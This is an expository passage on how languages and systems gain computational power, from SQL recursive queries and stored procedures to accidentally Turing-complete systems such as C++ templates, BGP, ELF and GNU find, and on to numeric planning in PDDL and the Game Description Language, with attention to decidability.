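The standard accepts a recursive query only if it is monotone and linear. A query is monotone if adding rows to its input never removes rows from its output. Salihoğlu (2025), in *Recursion in SQL & (optional) Datalog*, gives examples of non-monotone queries whose results never settle. One query starts with the numbers 1 and 2 and adds the sum of its own previous result. The result becomes 1, 2, 3, then 1, 2, 6, then 1, 2, 9, and so on, because each new sum replaces the last. Another query puts everyone who is not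 in group S into group P, and everyone who is not in P into S. If both groups start empty, everyone joins both in the next round and leaves both in the round after that.

To keep recursion monotone, the standard bars several ordinary features from the recursive part of a query. Hirn and Grust's *A Fix for the Fixation on Fixpoints* lists negation, outer joins, removal of duplicates with DISTINCT, grouping, and aggregates such as sums and maximums. These restrictions can complicate simple queries. For example, if a product is ready on the day its last component arrives, the obvious query for that day takes a maximum at every level of components. But Herlihy and colleagues report that all widely used commercial databases officially support only monotone recursion, so the programmer has to move the maximum outside the recursive part.

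A query is linear if its recursive part refers to its own result only once. The database can then work with the latest rows alone, which is faster. Herlihy and colleagues tested a query that breaks this rule, using a chain of three links like the bicycle's. The query joined the result with itself (x contains z if x contains y and y contains z), and PostgreSQL 15 and DuckDB 1.1 both returned five rows instead of six. In the bicycle example, they joined the new rows bicycle–hub and wheel–bearing only with each other, found no match, and stopped before reaching bicycle–bearing. A wrong answer like this is probably worse for users than an endless query, because they are less likely to notice it.

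McSherry (2023), in *Recursion in Materialize*, counts four pages of restrictions in his copy of the standard and shows that the linearity rule is easy to evade. The rule limits how often the recursive table's name can appear, so a user can give the table a second name and repeat that one freely. PostgreSQL accepts such a query and evaluates it as if it were linear.

### Why new values remove the guarantee

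The parts query can return only names already in `parts`. With 1,000 different names there are at most a million pairs, and every round except the last adds at least one new pair. More generally, n values in k columns allow at most nᵏ different rows, so a monotone recursive query that only rearranges existing values still takes polynomial time. This bound relies on UNION, which discards duplicates. UNION ALL keeps them, so on a table with a cycle the query would keep finding the same pairs and run forever.

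Arithmetic breaks the bound because it creates values that were not in the data. Salihoğlu's example is a query that adds up the cost of every route between two places. If the only link goes from place 1 to place 2 and costs 10, the query ends at once. After someone adds a link back that costs 5, there are routes from 1 to 2 costing 10, 25, 40 and so on without end. Testing the same query before the second link was added would not have revealed the problem.

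Recursion and addition are enough to build a two-counter machine, which Minsky proved can simulate any Turing machine. One row can hold the machine's state and two counters, and a separate table can list its instructions. In each round, a join finds the instruction for the current state, checks whether the counters are zero, and produces a row with the next state and the new counter values. This query is monotone and linear, so it meets both of the standard's conditions.

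### A cyclic tag system in PostgreSQL

The best-known proof that SQL is Turing-complete is a single query by Andrew Gierth for PostgreSQL 8.4, on the PostgreSQL wiki page *Cyclic Tag System*. The query implements a cyclic tag system, which has a string of bits and a list of shorter strings, called productions, that it uses in rotation. At each step, the system deletes the first bit of the string and, if that bit was 1, appends the current production to the end. Matthew Cook had proved that such a system can simulate any Turing machine, given suitable productions and a suitable starting string.

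Gierth's example uses the productions 110, 01 and 0000 and starts from the string 1:

| Step | String before | Current production | String after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 01 | 1001 |
| 3 | 1001 | 0000 | 0010000 |
| 4 | 0010000 | 110 | 010000 |
| 5 | 010000 | 01 | 10000 |
| 6 | 10000 | 0000 | 00000000 |

Only zeros are left after step 6, so each later step deletes one, and the string is empty after step 14. Other productions can keep a string from ever becoming empty.

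The query stores each bit as a row with a step number and a position, and WITH RECURSIVE repeats the step. An outer join fetches the current production if the first bit is 1, and keeps the other bits even when there is nothing to fetch. A CASE expression, SQL's version of "if", moves each old bit forward one place and puts the new ones at the end. A window function finds the end by computing the highest position across all the rows and making it available to each row. Ordinary arithmetic advances the step number, picks the production and calculates the new positions.

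Recursion and arithmetic are enough for the proof, and the two-counter query shows that the other features are conveniences. The wiki describes the query as conforming to the 2003 standard, but it contains an outer join, which seems to conflict with Hirn and Grust's list of barred features. Its window function is also not monotone, because one extra row can change the maximum, but PostgreSQL accepts it.

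Fabien Coelho then looked for other ways to get the same power. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Turing Machine (with recursive)* reproduces his recursive query that simulates a Turing machine without an outer join. His *Turing Machine in SQL (4/5)* also avoids WITH RECURSIVE. Instead, an ordinary SQL function reads the current symbol from a tape stored in a table, writes the new symbol, and calls itself with the next state and position until it reaches a final state. Coelho expected this to run, perhaps with small changes, on versions before 8.4, the first to support recursive queries. If so, PostgreSQL could simulate a Turing machine before it had recursive queries, the feature usually held responsible for that power. He also notes that his tape positions are integers of limited size, so strictly speaking the machine is a very large finite automaton, as any real computer is.

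### Stored procedures and functions as the escape hatch

Functions and procedures are SQL's escape hatch, and they are older than recursive queries. Oracle released PL/SQL, a procedural language based on Ada, in 1991. An international standard for procedural extensions to SQL followed in 1996. A stored procedure is a program that the database keeps and runs on request, and it can change data. A user-defined function runs inside a query and returns a value or a table. A trigger runs automatically when someone changes a particular table. Most databases also accept procedures written in general-purpose languages such as Java and C#.

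In *Procedural Extensions of SQL*, Gupta and Ramachandra (2021) counted the procedural SQL objects in Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database service. They also examined the code of 6,682 such objects from seven proprietary systems in real use, including a retail platform and a supply chain tool.

| | Stored procedures | User-defined functions | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in Azure SQL Database | 1.77 billion | 627 million | 173.5 million |
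| Average number of statements in the sample | 13.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Share of the sample with an "if" | 55% | 37% | 44% |
| Share of the sample with a loop | 11% | 7% | 8% |

Some of this code is elaborate, and one procedure had "if" blocks nested 90 deep. But about nine in ten of the objects contain no loop, although some call other objects that may. Most programmers therefore seem to have used the escape hatch for convenience, such as naming a calculation and reusing it, rather than for computations that plain SQL cannot express. Many of them might have stayed within a restricted language that had better ways to name and reuse things.

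User-defined functions slow queries down. Traditionally, the optimiser plans a query without examining the functions it calls, and the database then runs each function once for every qualifying row, one statement after another. Gupta and Ramachandra tested a function that did a single lookup in a small table. When a simple query called it, the function took up nearly all the running time. Even in a complex query, its share was over 70% beyond 100,000 rows. Functions also scaled badly. In one database, one function took 270 times as long on ten times as much data. In *Dear User-Defined Functions, Inlining isn't working out so great for us*, Franz, Arch and colleagues say that functions have been the bane of databases for decades because they block optimisation.

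The main remedy has been inlining, which translates procedural code back into plain SQL. For instance, an "if" statement can become a CASE expression. The optimiser can then plan the whole query together. Microsoft included inlining in SQL Server 2019, and a revised version of *The Key to Effective UDF Optimization* reports speedups of up to 1,000 times from inlining in a commercial database. But translating a whole function can produce a query too complicated to plan well. Arch, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore inlined only the pieces that help the optimiser. On average, their method ran 298.73 times faster than ordinary inlining on SQL Server, but only 1.29 times faster on DuckDB. *QURE* (Siddiqui, König and colleagues, 2025) uses AI to help with the rewriting and verifies the results automatically.

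Recursive queries have a similar problem, with less progress on it. *Raqlet* (2025) reports that databases still optimise only the non-recursive parts of SQL.

### Caps on recursion, and proposals to loosen it

Databases cannot determine in advance which recursive queries will end, so many limit the number of rounds of recursion. Salihoğlu describes systems that stop with an error after a maximum number of rounds, such as 100. The default maximum is 100 in SQL Server and 1,000 in MySQL, and users can change both. PostgreSQL has no such maximum, so users have to set a time limit or cancel the query themselves.

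A cap on rounds is only a crude limit on a query's work. A cap of 100 rejects a harmless query over a chain of 150 links, but allows a query that doubles its rows every round to produce more than a billion by round 30. Counting every operation against a limit, as some later systems do, would stop the second query. Oracle, PostgreSQL and MariaDB also offer a CYCLE clause, which detects when a chain of rows returns to values it has already passed through. This can stop the route query when a route revisits a place, but it can't stop a query that just counts upwards.

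Herlihy and colleagues instead try to catch dangerous queries before they reach the database. TyQL, their library for the programming language Scala, checks whether a query is monotone and linear, whether it discards duplicates, and whether it creates new values. If a query fails a check that matters for the chosen database, the program does not compile. This is re-restriction, which means removing power from a language, or replacing the language with a weaker one, after the power has caused harm. Users can switch off most of the checks because some queries that fail them are safe. The route query, for instance, always ends on data without cycles.

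In 2023, Hirn and Grust argued that the monotonicity rules force people to write contorted recursive queries, even though databases evaluate them with a simple loop. They built on WITH ITERATIVE, a construct that other researchers proposed in 2017, and used the loop itself to define what a query means, so that its recursive part can contain any query. They also added two variants of the construct. In one, each row has a key, and a new row replaces any older row with the same key. In the other, each row is assigned the number of later rounds that can read it.

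They tested keyed rows by finding which nodes of a graph are connected. Every node starts with its own number as a label, then repeatedly takes the smallest label among its neighbours, and the query keeps one row per node. A standard recursive query has to list every pair of connected nodes before it can pick the smallest label. On six graphs, the keyed version ran 9 to 278 times faster. For a graph of 36,692 nodes, it reduced the stored result from 43 gigabytes to about 1.1 megabytes.

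These gains come with the loss of a guarantee that still held for simple recursive queries. Under the standard's rules, a query that discards duplicates and creates no new values always ends. With keyed rows, a query can switch a single row between 0 and 1 forever, even though its table never grows.

Other systems have also dropped the standard's limits on recursion. Materialize, McSherry's company, imposes none of them, and he acknowledges that a computation may never stop. Feldera's *Mutually-Recursive Queries* also warns that Feldera's extensions make SQL Turing-complete and that users can write queries that never end.

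## Systems found to be Turing-complete by accident, since 1994

SQL's designers added recursive queries on purpose, but other systems turned out to be Turing-complete by accident. People usually discovered this when someone built a computer in one of them. Security researchers call such a computer a weird machine.

To prove that a system is Turing-complete, a person needs a way to store state, a way to make the next step depend on that state, and a way to repeat steps. They then arrange these parts to simulate a machine already known to be Turing-complete. According to *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), people seldom simulate a Turing machine directly, because a simpler equivalent is usually more convenient. Gierth's SQL query, for example, simulated a cyclic tag system.

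| System | What stores state | What makes choices | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ templates | Nested names of types | A special version of a template for each case | A template that refers to itself |
| BGP, the internet's routing protocol | Two networks with two stable arrangements | Ranked lists of acceptable routes | Three networks that never settle |
| ELF, the Linux program format | Values in a table of symbols | An entry whose effect depends on whether a field is zero | The loader's own loop over its tables |
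| GNU find, a file search tool | Names of nested directories | Tests on each directory's path | A search that visits directories it has just created |

### C++ templates

A C++ template is a pattern from which the compiler generates code. A programmer can write one template for lists in general, and the compiler produces a version for lists of numbers when the program needs it, a step called instantiation. A template can take numbers as parameters, refer to itself with different parameters, and have special versions for particular parameters.

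In 1994 Erwin Unruh of Siemens showed the C++ committee a program that did not compile, as Modernes C++'s *Template Metaprogramming* recounts. The compiler's error messages listed prime numbers. In the code, which DevPath reproduces, a template tests 9 by checking whether 8 divides it, then refers to itself to check 7, 6 and so on down to 2. The program then tries to store a 1 for each prime, and a 0 for every other number, in a variable whose type accepts only the 0. The compiler therefore reported an error for each prime, naming a type that contained the number, such as `D<7>`.

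Veldhuizen's *C++ Templates are Turing Complete* later sketched a proof of what was by then a folk theorem. He represented each state and symbol of a Turing machine as an empty type and the tape as a nested type, so the tape a#a, where # is a blank, becomes `Pair<A,Pair<Blank,Pair<A,Nil> > >`. For each rule of the machine, a specialization of one template gives the next state and action. Another template holds the whole configuration and refers to the next one.

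His example machine replaces every a with a blank. In state q0, it blanks out an a and enters q1, or halts if it reads a blank. In q1, it moves right from a blank and returns to q0. It takes seven steps on aaa, and the compiler's error message lists every configuration along the way.

The proof assumes a compiler with no limit on instantiations, in which case no algorithm can decide whether a given program will ever finish compiling. Real compilers limit how deeply instantiations can nest, and the C++ committee originally recommended allowing at least 17 levels. But a depth limit does little to limit the work, as with SQL's cap on rounds of recursion. Veldhuizen wrote a short template that refers to itself five times at each level, producing 5¹⁷ instantiations, or about 763 billion, within 17 levels. The standard now recommends at least 1,024 levels, according to the reference page *Template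 Metaprogramming*.

### Routing policies and rewrite rules

The internet is made up of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which destinations they can reach and by which path. Each network's operator decides which routes to accept and which to prefer. In its simplest form, this policy is a ranked list, with no variables or loops.

*Using Routers to Build Logic Circuits* (Chiesa, Cittadini and colleagues, 2013) showed that such lists can act as logic gates. A network represents 1 if it has a route to a given destination and 0 if it doesn't. In a NOT gate, network R always has a route available through B but prefers one through the input network I. The output network O accepts only the route that goes through R and then B. If I has a route, R uses it and O has no route. If I has none, R uses B and O gets a route. In an OR gate, R accepts a route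 from either of two inputs, and O accepts any route R passes on.

Two networks can act as memory if each has a direct route but prefers to go through the other. If both did so, traffic would go in a circle, so one ends up using its direct route, and which one does so stores a bit. Three networks in a ring, each preferring to go through the next, never settle on their routes, so they can act as a clock. Both arrangements had troubled network operators for over a decade before anyone used them as computer parts.

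A finite network can simulate only a Turing machine with a finite tape. Even so, deciding whether a BGP configuration will settle is PSPACE-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. An infinite network could simulate a full Turing machine, which would make the question undecidable.

Operators can avoid the problem by following three rules, known as the Gao–Rexford conditions. A network must prefer routes from its customers. It must not pass routes from one provider or peer to another, where a peer is a network it exchanges traffic with on equal terms. No chain of customers may lead back to its start. If every network follows all three rules, routing always settles, and a fast algorithm can compute the result. If networks may break any one of them, arbitrary circuits become possible again.

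Web servers use rules similar to routing policies, but on a smaller scale, to rewrite the addresses of incoming requests. Masella (2015), in *Configuration Pinocchio*, reports that the rewrite rules of the Apache and NGINX servers are Turing-complete, and that Roland Illig used them to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The rewrite system in BIND, a server that looks up internet names, is not Turing-complete.

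### File formats

Linux program files use a format called ELF, which contains tables as well as machine code. The symbol table lists named functions and data. Relocation entries list the addresses that the loader, the software that prepares a program to run, must fill in once everything has a location in memory. In *“Weird Machines” in ELF*, Shapiro, Bratus and Smith wrote a compiler that translates a tiny Turing-complete language, without its input and output commands, into these tables.

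Their compiler uses symbols as registers and three kinds of relocation entry to copy values and add to them. ELF has no entry for jumping to another instruction, so they used the loop in which the loader goes through each file's tables. Their entries change the loader's records so that it returns to the same file and starts at an entry they chose. For a conditional jump, they used a kind of symbol that the loader reads as a plain value or calls as a function, depending on whether one field is zero.

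Anyone who can edit these tables can usually edit the machine code too, so the result adds little to what an attacker can do. It matters for tools that check program files, because a tool that inspects only the code would miss a computation in the tables.

JBIG2, a compression format for black-and-white scans, has no loops, but its decoder can combine a stored image with the page using AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. Beer and Groß (2021) explain that XOR with 1 gives NOT, and that applying NOT to the result of AND gives NAND, which is enough to build any logic circuit. FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones, used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer with registers and a 64-bit adder. The attack also needed a bug in the decoder that let commands reach memory outside the page. Apple fixed the bug in September 2021.

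JBIG2 itself does not seem to be Turing-complete, although Beer and Groß describe it that way. The decoder runs each command once, in order, so a file describes a circuit of fixed size, and decoding always finishes. Beer and Groß (2022) describe a later stage of the same attack, which used a small Apple query language that had allowed calls to arbitrary methods since 2007. Apple responded by reducing the language's power in iOS 15.1.

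### Other cases

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a running catalogue of such systems, argues that almost any sufficiently complex system may turn out to be Turing-complete unless its designers carefully prevent it. Known cases include the text editor sed, a single instruction of x86 processors, and the card game Magic: The Gathering. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) gives a proof sketch for the protocol that secures web connections. In 2011 a demonstration used HTML and CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, to run Rule 110, a Turing-complete rule for updating a row of cells. Eli and Jonas later argued in *CSS is actually “Turing Complete”* that this demonstration did not qualify as Turing-complete, and published a modified version. Rebane's *x86CSS* (2026) runs machine code compiled from a C program and can do so without JavaScript. It relies on recent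 additions to CSS, including conditions and custom functions, and TechSpot reports that it works only in browsers based on Chromium. It runs at about 5 cycles a second, according to Conffab's *Putting the C in CSS Crimes*, compared with 5 million for the original x86 chip.

### What the proofs establish

Full Turing-completeness requires unlimited room for template instantiations, networks or files. Any real system is finite, so a tool could in principle examine all of its states, but this is little help in practice. A compiler that has to process 763 billion instantiations will not finish in a useful time, and the hardness result for BGP already applies to finite networks.

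A stronger objection applies when a person has to drive the computation. The 2011 CSS demonstration needed someone to press keys to advance it, and Magic players carry out each step themselves. The browser does a limited amount of work per key press and then waits, so the page can't run forever on its own. Current CSS no longer has this limit. In *Show HN*, a forum discussion of x86CSS, Rebane explains that her clock needs no user input, unlike an earlier one that required the user to hold the mouse.

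The proofs also do not show that ordinary users write such programs, and for most of these systems there is little sign that they do. C++ templates are an exception. In *C++ Templates as Partial Evaluation*, Veldhuizen calls template computation accidental and awkward, but says it became somewhat popular because it let scientific libraries offer high-level abstractions without making programs slower. The C++ standard later added a library to support it.

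Turing-completeness is also a poor measure of danger. Shapiro and colleagues say a Turing-complete weird machine is no more dangerous in practice than a finite automaton that gives an attacker the same control. They used just nine relocation entries and one symbol to plant a demonstration backdoor in a common network tool. This used only part of the power they had found. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) examines a later attack that also used an image format. The initial guess that it would contain another weird machine was completely wrong.

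Accidental Turing-completeness arguably matters only when untrusted people supply the specification or when someone needs an analyser to succeed. A programmer whose own template makes the compiler run forever can stop it and fix the template. Masella warns that every address sent to an Apache server is a program, but the site's owner writes the rewrite rules, and visitors supply only the input. A visitor could run arbitrary programs only if those rules happened to form a universal machine.

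An analyser has to handle every legal input. This affects even simple tools. In C++, the line `a * b;` multiplies two values if `a` is a number, but declares a pointer called `b` if `a` is a type. Templates can make whether `a` is a type depend on an arbitrary computation, so no tool can work out the grammatical structure of every C++ program, as *Parsing C++ is literally undecidable* (2013) points out.

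I think the reply is right about tools that promise an answer for every input, but a tool can also answer "don't know".

Compilers already do something similar when they report an error at their depth limit, and a routing tool could accept only configurations that meet the Gao–Rexford conditions. Masella's claim that Turing-complete configurations can't be checked for correctness is therefore too strong. However, a hostile author can write specifications that the tool fails to decide. A tool that checks specifications from untrusted authors has to reject those, so its users are left with a smaller language, and which specifications belong to it depends on the tool.

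### Checking the whole language after each addition

GNU find shows how a few useful options can add up. It searches a directory tree for files that meet given conditions, and can run a command on each one. Oka (2026), in *Turing Completeness of GNU find*, starts with an endless loop that also uses mkdir, the command that creates directories:

```
mkdir x
find x -execdir mkdir {}/x ;
```

The search visits the directory x, creates another x inside it, then visits the new directory and repeats the process. Oka simulated a 2-tag system by adding tests that set each new directory's name according to the path so far. A 2-tag system repeatedly deletes the first two symbols of a string and appends a string that depends on the first of them.

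In practice the loop needs `-execdir`, which runs a command from the directory containing the current file. The older option `-exec` passes the whole path, which soon becomes too long. The construction has worked since a version released in 2005. In 2022 find gained `-files0-from`, which reads the list of places to search from a file. On its own, this option is a convenient way to supply a long list, but because find could already write to files, a search can now keep extending the list it is reading. Oka used this to simulate a two-counter machine with find alone.

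Oka's first proof that find with mkdir is Turing-complete used backreferences to copy text, but he then found a proof that stores patterns in directory names instead. Banning backreferences would therefore not have prevented Turing-completeness. It is still unknown whether the POSIX version of find is Turing-complete with mkdir, because it lacks the option for testing paths against regular expressions. The standard also doesn't specify whether find visits directories created during a search, so even the basic loop depends on the implementation. Anyone who wants to guarantee that every specification finishes therefore has to recheck the guarantee after each addition, for the language together with its implementation and every command it can call.

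## Planning and game description languages gain numbers and outside code, since 1998

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. In 1998 Drew McDermott and a committee published PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that researchers could run different planners on the same problems. PDDL gained most of its power publicly, unlike GNU find. The organisers of planning competitions designed new versions, gave their reasons, and recorded which planners could handle them.

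A PDDL problem consists of facts, which are true or false, and actions, which have preconditions and effects. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) gives an example with a car and a truck. The action `drive` requires that a vehicle is in one city, can reach the next, and has fuel. It moves the vehicle and lowers its fuel by one level, from full to half or from half to empty. The car starts in Paris with a full tank and the truck in Rome with half a tank, and the goal is for them to swap places. They can do this in three drives, with the car going to Berlin and then Rome, and the truck going to Paris.

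Only 14 facts can change here, since each of the two vehicles can be in any of four cities and have any of three fuel levels. That allows at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, situations, and a planner can search them all. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ situations, so an algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete, and the shortest plan may have exponentially many steps.

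### Numbers, durations and processes

McDermott's PDDL had a notation for numbers, but the planning competitions of 1998 and 2000 did not use it. Fox and Long, who organised the 2002 competition, wanted problems closer to real applications, so they defined PDDL2.1. An action for pouring one jug into another could now require that the second have enough room, and update both amounts. Actions could also have durations, and a problem could include a metric for judging plans, such as "use as little energy as possible".

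Fox and Long kept some restrictions on purpose. An action can't take a number as an argument, so "fly at altitude x" is impossible unless the author lists the altitudes. This is because many planners list every possible action before searching, which works only if there are finitely many. For a similar reason, PDDL2.1 has no functions that return objects, because they could make the set of objects infinite. *Handling Infinite Domain Parameters in Planning Through Best-First Search* (2025) relaxes the first restriction by letting actions take numbers that the planner picks from a bounded range.

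PDDL2.1 can also describe quantities that change continuously during an action. For example, a cook can add an egg while a pan of water is heating, provided the water is between 90 and 95 degrees at that moment. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) describes a further extension, PDDL+, in which processes and events happen without the planner choosing them. Opening a tap might start a process that fills a sink, and an event floods the floor when the sink is full.

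Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a tool can simulate the plan step by step. The 2002 competition produced about 5,000 plans, which Fox and Long's validator had to check automatically. Validation stays tractable even with continuous change, as long as the quantities follow linear or quadratic functions that do not interact.

Finding a plan is undecidable in general for hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuous change. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that a planner's failure on such a problem doesn't show whether a plan exists. Some narrower cases are decidable, including one where every continuous variable restarts at a set value whenever its rate of change alters, and conditions never compare variables that change at different rates. Planning with durations is also decidable if no action can overlap with another run of itself.

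Two later versions added features that do not affect decidability. PDDL2.2, for the 2004 competition, added derived predicates, facts that follow from others by rules. For example, block A is above block B if A is on B, or on a block that is above B. These rules may be recursive, but as in SQL's recursive queries, they can't depend on the absence of a fact that they derive. Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2011), in *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4*, justify the addition partly on the grounds that rewriting a problem without derived predicates can make the description or the plan exponentially longer.

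PDDL3, for the 2006 competition, added preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty, and conditions on the whole course of a plan, such as "visit the depot before the airport". A finite automaton can check such a condition, so a problem with finitely many facts still has finitely many situations.

### Which uses of numbers stay decidable

In 2002 Malte Helmert classified planning problems by how their goals, preconditions and effects may use numeric variables, to determine which uses make planning undecidable. The table shows decidable and undecidable cases for variables that hold whole numbers.

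| What actions may do | What conditions may test | Is the existence of a plan decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Set a variable to a listed constant | One variable against a constant | Yes, because only finitely many values occur |
| Add positive constants | One variable against a constant | Yes, because all values above the largest constant behave alike |
| Add and subtract constants | Linear conditions, in the goal only | Yes, because only how often each action occurs affects the numbers |
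| Add 1 | A polynomial equation, in the goal only | No, because this amounts to solving any equation in whole numbers |
| Add and subtract 1 | Whether a variable is zero, in preconditions | No, because actions can then simulate counters |

The last case needs only simple actions. Suppose line 3 of a program for a two-counter machine is "if a is zero, go to line 5; otherwise subtract 1 from a and go to line 4", and line 4 is "add 1 to b and go to line 3". In PDDL, each numeric variable is a counter, and a fact records the current line:

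```
(:action line3-zero :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (line3) (= (a) 0))
  :effect (and (not (line3)) (line5)))
(:action line3-subtract :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (line3) (> (a) 0))
  :effect (and (not (line3)) (line4) (decrease (a) 1)))
(:action line4-add :parameters ()
  :precondition (line4)
  :effect (and (not (line4)) (line3) (increase (b) 1)))
```

Only one action is possible at a time, so the plan is a record of the program's run. If a starts at 2 and b at 0, the plan is subtract, add, subtract, add, zero, and b ends at 2. If the goal is to reach the program's last line, a plan exists exactly when the program stops, and whether a two-counter machine stops is undecidable.

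Later work narrowed down how many numeric variables make planning undecidable. In simple numeric planning, actions add constants to variables and conditions are linear. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, recount that Helmert had shown that this kind of planning is decidable with one numeric variable and undecidable with three. In 2023 Gnad and colleagues proved that it is undecidable with two numeric variables and one true-or-false fact. Helal and Lakemeyer then proved that it is decidable with two numeric variables alone.

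One fact makes such a difference because it can record which calculation a plan is carrying out. Suppose a rule halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Two variables can carry out either calculation. To triple x, for instance, a plan repeatedly subtracts 1 from x and adds 3 to y. But both variables are then in use, so neither can also record which calculation is in progress.

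For two numeric variables, Helal and Lakemeyer treat each situation as a point on a plane. The preconditions divide the plane into finitely many regions, and the same actions are available throughout each region. The points where plans can leave a region form finitely many evenly spaced sequences. Their algorithm searches over whole sequences, so it can cover infinitely many points and still finish.

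People still build numeric planners despite undecidability. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) uses conditions on one variable at a time and effects that add a constant, a combination that Helmert's construction shows to be undecidable. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* looks for decidable cases within a similar language by limiting how variables depend on one another. A planner that tries all plans in order of length will eventually find one if it exists, but may search forever if there is none.

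### Features that few planners supported

*The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2011) lists the tracks that 13 planners entered in 2002. The competition had no track for continuous change, processes or events, because the organisers judged that planners were not ready for them.

| Feature | Planners that entered |
|---|---|
| True-or-false facts only | 10 |
| Numbers | 7 |
| Fixed durations | 8 |
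| Durations that depend on the circumstances | 8 |
| Numbers and durations together | 5 |
| Continuous change, processes and events | No track |

Two of the five planners in the combined track relied on hand-written guidance for each kind of problem. A planner could also enter a track and do poorly on some of its problems. In one set of satellite problems, the goals were trivial, such as pointing each satellite at a target, and the metric rewarded collecting more data. The planner FF, which did very well on ordinary numeric problems, met the goals with short plans that collected no data.

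The number of competitors fell from 17 in 2000 to 14 in 2002, which Long and Fox attribute partly to the extensive language changes. It rose to 19 in 2004, when Hoffmann and Edelkamp made only minor additions to the language because researchers largely agreed that PDDL2.1 was still a significant challenge. They also supplied versions of some problems with the new features translated into old ones, so that more planners could take part.

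The planning language gained features before the tools could handle them, which the organisers intended as a way to set research goals. This probably did little harm to people with simpler problems, because each PDDL file lists the features it needs and a planner can reject a file that needs too much. Problems without numbers are also as decidable now as they were in 1998. Users of simple regular expressions fared worse because their patterns ran on engines built for backreferences.

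### Geometry and physics from outside code

Arithmetic on a few variables can't easily describe whether a robot's arm can reach behind a bottle without knocking it over. In 2009 Christian Dornhege and colleagues proposed semantic attachments, which let a PDDL problem call procedures in outside code. Some procedures check a precondition, such as whether another box will fit into a partly loaded van. Others compute new values for numeric variables after an action.

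A planner can run such a procedure but has no access to its internal workings. With an ordinary condition, it can work backwards from the goal. If the goal is at least 5 litres in a jug and an action adds 2, the jug must hold at least 3 before the action. This is the goal regression in the title of *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*. The planner can't work backwards in this way from a packing procedure that only answers yes or no for a complete arrangement of boxes.

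Attachments also interfere with the estimates that guide a search. Many planners estimate the distance to a goal by solving an easier problem in which facts never become false. In that problem, a box that has moved is in both its old and new places, and a packing procedure cannot return a meaningful result for such a state. If the procedure never returns, the planner will not finish either, even if the PDDL part of the problem has only a few facts.

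Some problems also need outside code to supply new objects. This need had already come up in 2002 in Settlers, a set of problems where plans build things such as resource centres. PDDL2.1 can't name an object that a plan creates, so the organisers listed spare names in advance. Long and Fox report that the spare names greatly increased the number of possible actions, and that fully automated planners solved only 6 of the 20 problems.

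PDDLStream, which Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling published in 2020, gets new objects from procedures called streams. One stream might take a cup and return one possible grasp after another, and another might return collision-free paths for the arm. A PDDL declaration for each stream specifies what its inputs must satisfy and what will be true of its outputs. The planner can therefore draft a plan with placeholders, such as "some grasp of the cup" and "some path to the shelf", then call the streams to fill them in. If a stream finds no suitable path, the planner tries another draft.

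The declarations restore some of the analysability lost by using a bare procedure, but the planner can't check whether they are true. If the path generator uses a model of the cup without its handle, the plan will pass every check in PDDL, but the handle may still hit the shelf. The planner also can't conclude that a task is impossible because the first thousand grasps failed, since the next might work. There may now be infinitely many objects, which Fox and Long had tried to prevent by leaving out functions that return objects.

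### The Game Description Language

General game playing is a field of AI in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without human help. Since 2005 its competitions have used the Game Description Language (GDL), which was developed mainly at Stanford. A GDL description consists of logical rules like those of Datalog, with keywords for the parts of a game. For example, `init` marks a fact that holds at the start, `true` a fact that holds now, `legal` a permitted move, and `next` a fact that will hold after the current move.

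Unlike Datalog, GDL can build new names from old ones. If `zero` is a name, so are `(s zero)` and `(s (s zero))`. To prevent rules from building names forever, GDL has a recursion restriction. When a rule depends on its own conclusion, directly or through other rules, each argument it passes around this loop must be a fixed name, appear in the conclusion, or come from a fact outside the loop. This keeps the number of facts in any one position finite, but as Bonnet and Saffidine, in *On the Complexity of General Game Playing*, explain, it is not enough to limit them over a whole game. Two lines are enough to see why:

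```
(init (count zero))
(<= (next (count (s ?n))) (true (count ?n)))
```

The second line adds one to the count on every turn. This doesn't break the restriction, because the program running the game, rather than a rule in the description, turns `next` facts into `true` facts between turns, so the count can grow without limit. A similar rule can subtract one, and `(true (count zero))` tests for zero, so two such counts form a two-counter machine.

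Saffidine proved that GDL is Turing-complete by turning any Turing machine into a one-player game that the player can win exactly when the machine accepts its input. As a result, no algorithm can always decide whether a game is winnable or whether a description is well formed. A well-formed GDL description must, among other things, ensure that every match ends.

He proposed applying the same restriction as if the description also contained rules that turn `next` facts into `true` facts and legal moves into actual ones. The second line above then fails the test, and a tool can detect this from the description alone. Saffidine examined more than 500 games from past competitions, and every syntactically correct one already passed, so none of those would have needed changes.

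Bonnet and Saffidine worked out how hard it is to decide whether a player can force a win under various restrictions:

| Restriction on the game | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Few variables, and nearly all facts change at most once, like marks in tic-tac-toe | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Few variables | PSPACE-complete | Exponential time |
| Saffidine's restriction only | Exponential memory | Doubly exponential time |
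| The original recursion restriction only | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The one-player result for few variables matches planning with true-or-false facts, since a one-player game is much like a planning problem.

### Hidden information and knowledge

The original GDL could describe chess but not poker, because every player saw every move. *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games* (Thielscher, 2010) added two keywords to make GDL-II. `random` names a player who chooses moves by chance, and `sees` controls what each player learns. In the paper's example, a random dealer gives Jane and Rick one card each from a pack of eight. Each sees only their own card, then bets everything or folds. They see each other's cards only if both bet everything.

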